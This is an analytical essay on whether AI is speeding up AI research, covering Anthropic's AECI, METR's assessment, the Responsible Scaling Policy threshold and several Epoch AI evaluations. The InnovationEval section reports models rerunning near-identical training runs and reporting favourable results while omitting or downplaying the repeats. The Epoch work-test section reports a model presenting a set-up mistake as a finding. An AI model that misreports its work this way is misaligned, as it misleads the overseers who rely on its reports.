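Anthropic first described its index, the AECI, in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on those evaluations, the AECI uses Epoch AI's statistical approach but covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Anthropic combined its own scores with Epoch AI's public data. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

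The notes give no breakdown by subject, and outsiders can't calculate the effective weight of coding or mathematics because the scores are unpublished. Even if the full list of benchmarks covers many subjects, the mix could be narrow for the newest models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depended heavily on the few harder ones. If those were mainly coding tasks, the AECI would mainly measure coding at that level.

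Anthropic looks for an acceleration by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it. The result depends on which model it chooses for the split.

| Model at the split | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

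A one-off jump also raises this ratio. Suppose an index rises by s points a year and the newest model, released T years after the split, lies J points above the old trend. A line from the split to that model gives

$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{J}{sT}$$

With s at 15 and a jump of 6 points, the ratio is 1.8 if the split is six months before the new model and 3.4 if it is two months before. A level shift at Mythos Preview would therefore explain the very high ratio for the latest split. Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards, but attributed the bend to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development.

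### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR had more evidence about later models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

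Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. As with time horizons, the size of the speed-up depends on how easy and hard tasks are spaced along the scale. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look larger.

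The unreleased models make a lasting increase in pace more plausible than a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. A jump may still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data quite well. Similarly, for the ECI in 2024, a jump combined with a steeper slope fitted about as well as a steeper slope alone.

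METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much was due to AI, and one researcher METR quoted favoured a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted.

Readers can check little of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material. The public evidence supports an acceleration on well-specified tasks, but gives outsiders little basis for judging the cause of that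 acceleration.

### Two companies, two speed-ups

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, suggests another. On this account, the ECI's acceleration in 2024 was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then held most of the records. Anthropic's own trend did not bend until late 2025. Each company would then have sped up once, by a factor of about two, and Anthropic's rise could be a delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

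ECI scores from before the index's method changed allow a rough check. The table gives the average pace between pairs of models from each company.

| Company | From | To | ECI gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, without reasoning | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 11.4 | 6 |
| OpenAI, with reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.2 | 16 |
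| OpenAI, with reasoning | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 16.0 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 15.3 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 13.2 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7.5 | 22 |

OpenAI's pace did not rise a second time over this period, which fits nostalgebraist's account. This also counts against the simple explanation that AI assistance sped up every leading company in 2026, although OpenAI's unreleased models may have improved faster than its public ones.

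Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile with a delayed effect of reasoning training. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, yet its pace over the following year was no faster than before. It had already been improving at about 15 points a year, the rate that OpenAI reached only with reasoning models. Any delay would have to come from how far Anthropic scaled up the training, which can't be determined from the scores. The last row covers only four months, so an error of 3 points in either score would change the pace in that row by about 9 points a year.

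If nostalgebraist is right, the 2024 pattern recurred at a different company from the same cause. METR's explanation implies a new cause, but the gain still shows up most clearly on tasks with easily checked answers.

### The policy threshold

These estimates matter beyond forecasting because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It also requires that the acceleration plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

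In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

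With estimates this close to 2, the domain mix can determine whether a measurement falls above or below that threshold. Suppose progress had been equally fast on checkable tasks and all others, then doubled in speed on checkable tasks only. An index with 90% of its effective weight on checkable tasks would show a speed-up of 1.9, and one with 50% would show 1.5. The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not apply to more complex work.

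The same assessment includes a much larger-sounding figure from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that such a figure could be consistent with only a doubling of overall progress.

Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power supplied a share c of past progress and keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

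$$\frac{2-c}{1-c}$$

This is 2.5 if computing power supplied a third of the progress and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, in which case making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. This matches the staff poll, but both numbers are uncertain, and a different balance between labour and experiments would change the result considerably.

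### Claude Fable 5.2 on the public ECI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the ECI, 5 points above the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

Fable 5.2's score was about 6 points above the September trend line for reasoning models, or five months of progress at that line's pace. The later switch to a Bayesian model may account for some of the lead, though Bogaart and colleagues say the switch moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Astra's published score rose more, from 166 in September to 169 in November, perhaps partly because Epoch AI had added new test results. If Fable 5.2's score included a similar 3-point increase, that would account for half of its lead.

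Bogaart and colleagues call the score just one data point on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Several more releases would help. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, two to three months of data were enough to reliably detect a twofold speed-up, but their method also often detected a speed-up when the pace had not changed.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI also tests models on work that its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a list of requirements that an employee would be expected to meet, and a model's score is the share it meets. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65% in October. However, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

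The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic test could confirm that Astra's program ran, but judging the experiment required noticing that its conclusion came from a mistake in the set-up.

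Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although their general scores on the ECI were roughly level.

If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's leading model improved from 65% to about 82% within weeks while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, so progress was not slow across the board. The average may also understate progress over time, because Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. For example, if a model scored 100% on that task and averaged 65% on nine others, removing it would lower the average from 68.5% to 65%.

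### InnovationEval

Research also requires new ideas, which Epoch AI tests with InnovationEval. An AI agent must try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published, without seeing their paper. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

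Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that improvement, but its method slowed training down. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for training time and leaving out improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

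Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and reported favourable results. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of ten equally good runs will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level, so a useless method can look successful. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A score based on the models' own reports would have been too high, and Epoch AI found the problem only by checking the work by hand.

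The design makes it hard to measure a trend. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO, so its score is weak evidence that models have become more inventive. Each new round needs a paper that the latest models haven't seen, and papers differ in difficulty. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe progress as exceptionally fast and think recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

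### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers also have to decide which ideas deserve their time. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM*, an early research update, notes that many benchmarks cover the engineering side of AI research but few cover this kind of choice. In *TASTE*, a separate test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), models pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

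Guessing would give 50%, so the best model got 37% of the way from chance to the human level. Even that figure is uncertain, because with 92 pairs a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

The result fell from 60% to 50% in the rerun. That shows no progress, but it isn't strong evidence of decline, because a drop of that size on so few pairs could be chance. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many pairs. The evidence for a gap to the human level is stronger than the evidence for a trend in either direction.

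### A low level or a slow pace

AI scores on a test can be low but rise quickly, as they have on the Remote Labor Index, where human evaluators compare AI work on real freelance projects with work by paid professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%.

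The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is only 13.3 percentage points but about 2.0 in log-odds, slightly more than the gain on GPQA Diamond in the year after o1. Better software around the models contributed to the increase. Still, the result is evidence that progress is not always slow on tasks that people grade.

The strongest evidence for slower progress comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that models can complete there with METR time horizons forecast from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons are 33 times (about five doublings) as long as the horizon measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one measured at Google.

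That gap concerns the level, and part of it may come from the conversion or from differences in how the companies and METR define a task. Naam's argument about pace relies on the fact that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate, and growth can fall below a steep forecast and still be fast. None of these tests has comparable results from before and after October 2025, so they can't show whether progress on work that depends on judgment sped up along with the AECI.
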